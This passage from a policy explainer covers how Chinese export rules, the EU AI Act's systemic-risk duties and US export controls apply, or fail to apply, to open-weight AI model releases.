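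Under either reading, companies have a reason to reduce their models' attack abilities, but reductions as modest as Moonshot's might not change a model's classification.

The draft is not yet law. China's Ministry of Commerce took comments on it until 15 November (商务部 2026), and five days later Akin still described the changes as a proposal whose scope was unsettled. The interim rule took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner. According to the ministry's published answers, companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a rule.

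The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be aimed at open releases, though the notice doesn't name them. On 22 October an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration had therefore delayed these companies by six days at most. The draft may have hurried some releases. ChinaTalk points out that the final rules would not cover weights already public, so companies with very large models had a reason to publish early.

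### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act regulates open-weight models directly but doesn't forbid publishing them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

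The developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses at the European level. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to new models on the European market, including foreign ones, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

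Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use about twice as much computing power as the EU AI Act's threshold, so the Act should cover China's biggest open models if their developers offer them in the EU. Chinese developers publish few safety tests, but this does not prove a breach, because the Act mostly requires them to give their assessments to regulators. Without public results, outsiders cannot tell whether the Act's requirements have changed anything.

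The Act's duty to reduce risk could in principle prevent a release. If a developer found an unacceptable danger and had no safeguard that would still work after the model was downloaded, it could comply only by keeping the weights private or removing the dangerous capability. But the Act doesn't say how much danger is unacceptable. A training threshold also misses small models that imitate larger ones.

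The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would take effect on a hosted model as quickly as the American order to Anthropic did, but it would come too late for copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

### Why export controls miss published weights

Export law controls transfers from one party to another. An official decides whether to grant a licence based on who will receive the technology and what they want it for. A company that posts weights on a public website has no particular recipient to name. Khawam argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

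American export rules generally exempt published technology because there is little point in restricting what anyone can already get. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For the same reason, it exempted open weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Every stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. China also exempts technology that is already public, for the same reason.

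The US government also can't use export licences to block models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, because they are not American exports. It can restrict the chips that Moonshot would use to train its next model. Amodei wants stricter chip limits and action against Chinese developers that distil American models. His critics reply that chip restrictions mainly speed up the growth of China's own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique. Even if Amodei is right about chips, the restrictions would slow the development of future models but would not affect those people have already downloaded.

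Beijing is better placed because it can refuse permission before a Chinese company uploads anything. A developer might try to escape by moving abroad, as the AI start-up Manus did when it moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and the companies had to reverse it. ChinaTalk explains that under the October draft, such a deal would need an export licence, and relocating would not free a company from Chinese control.
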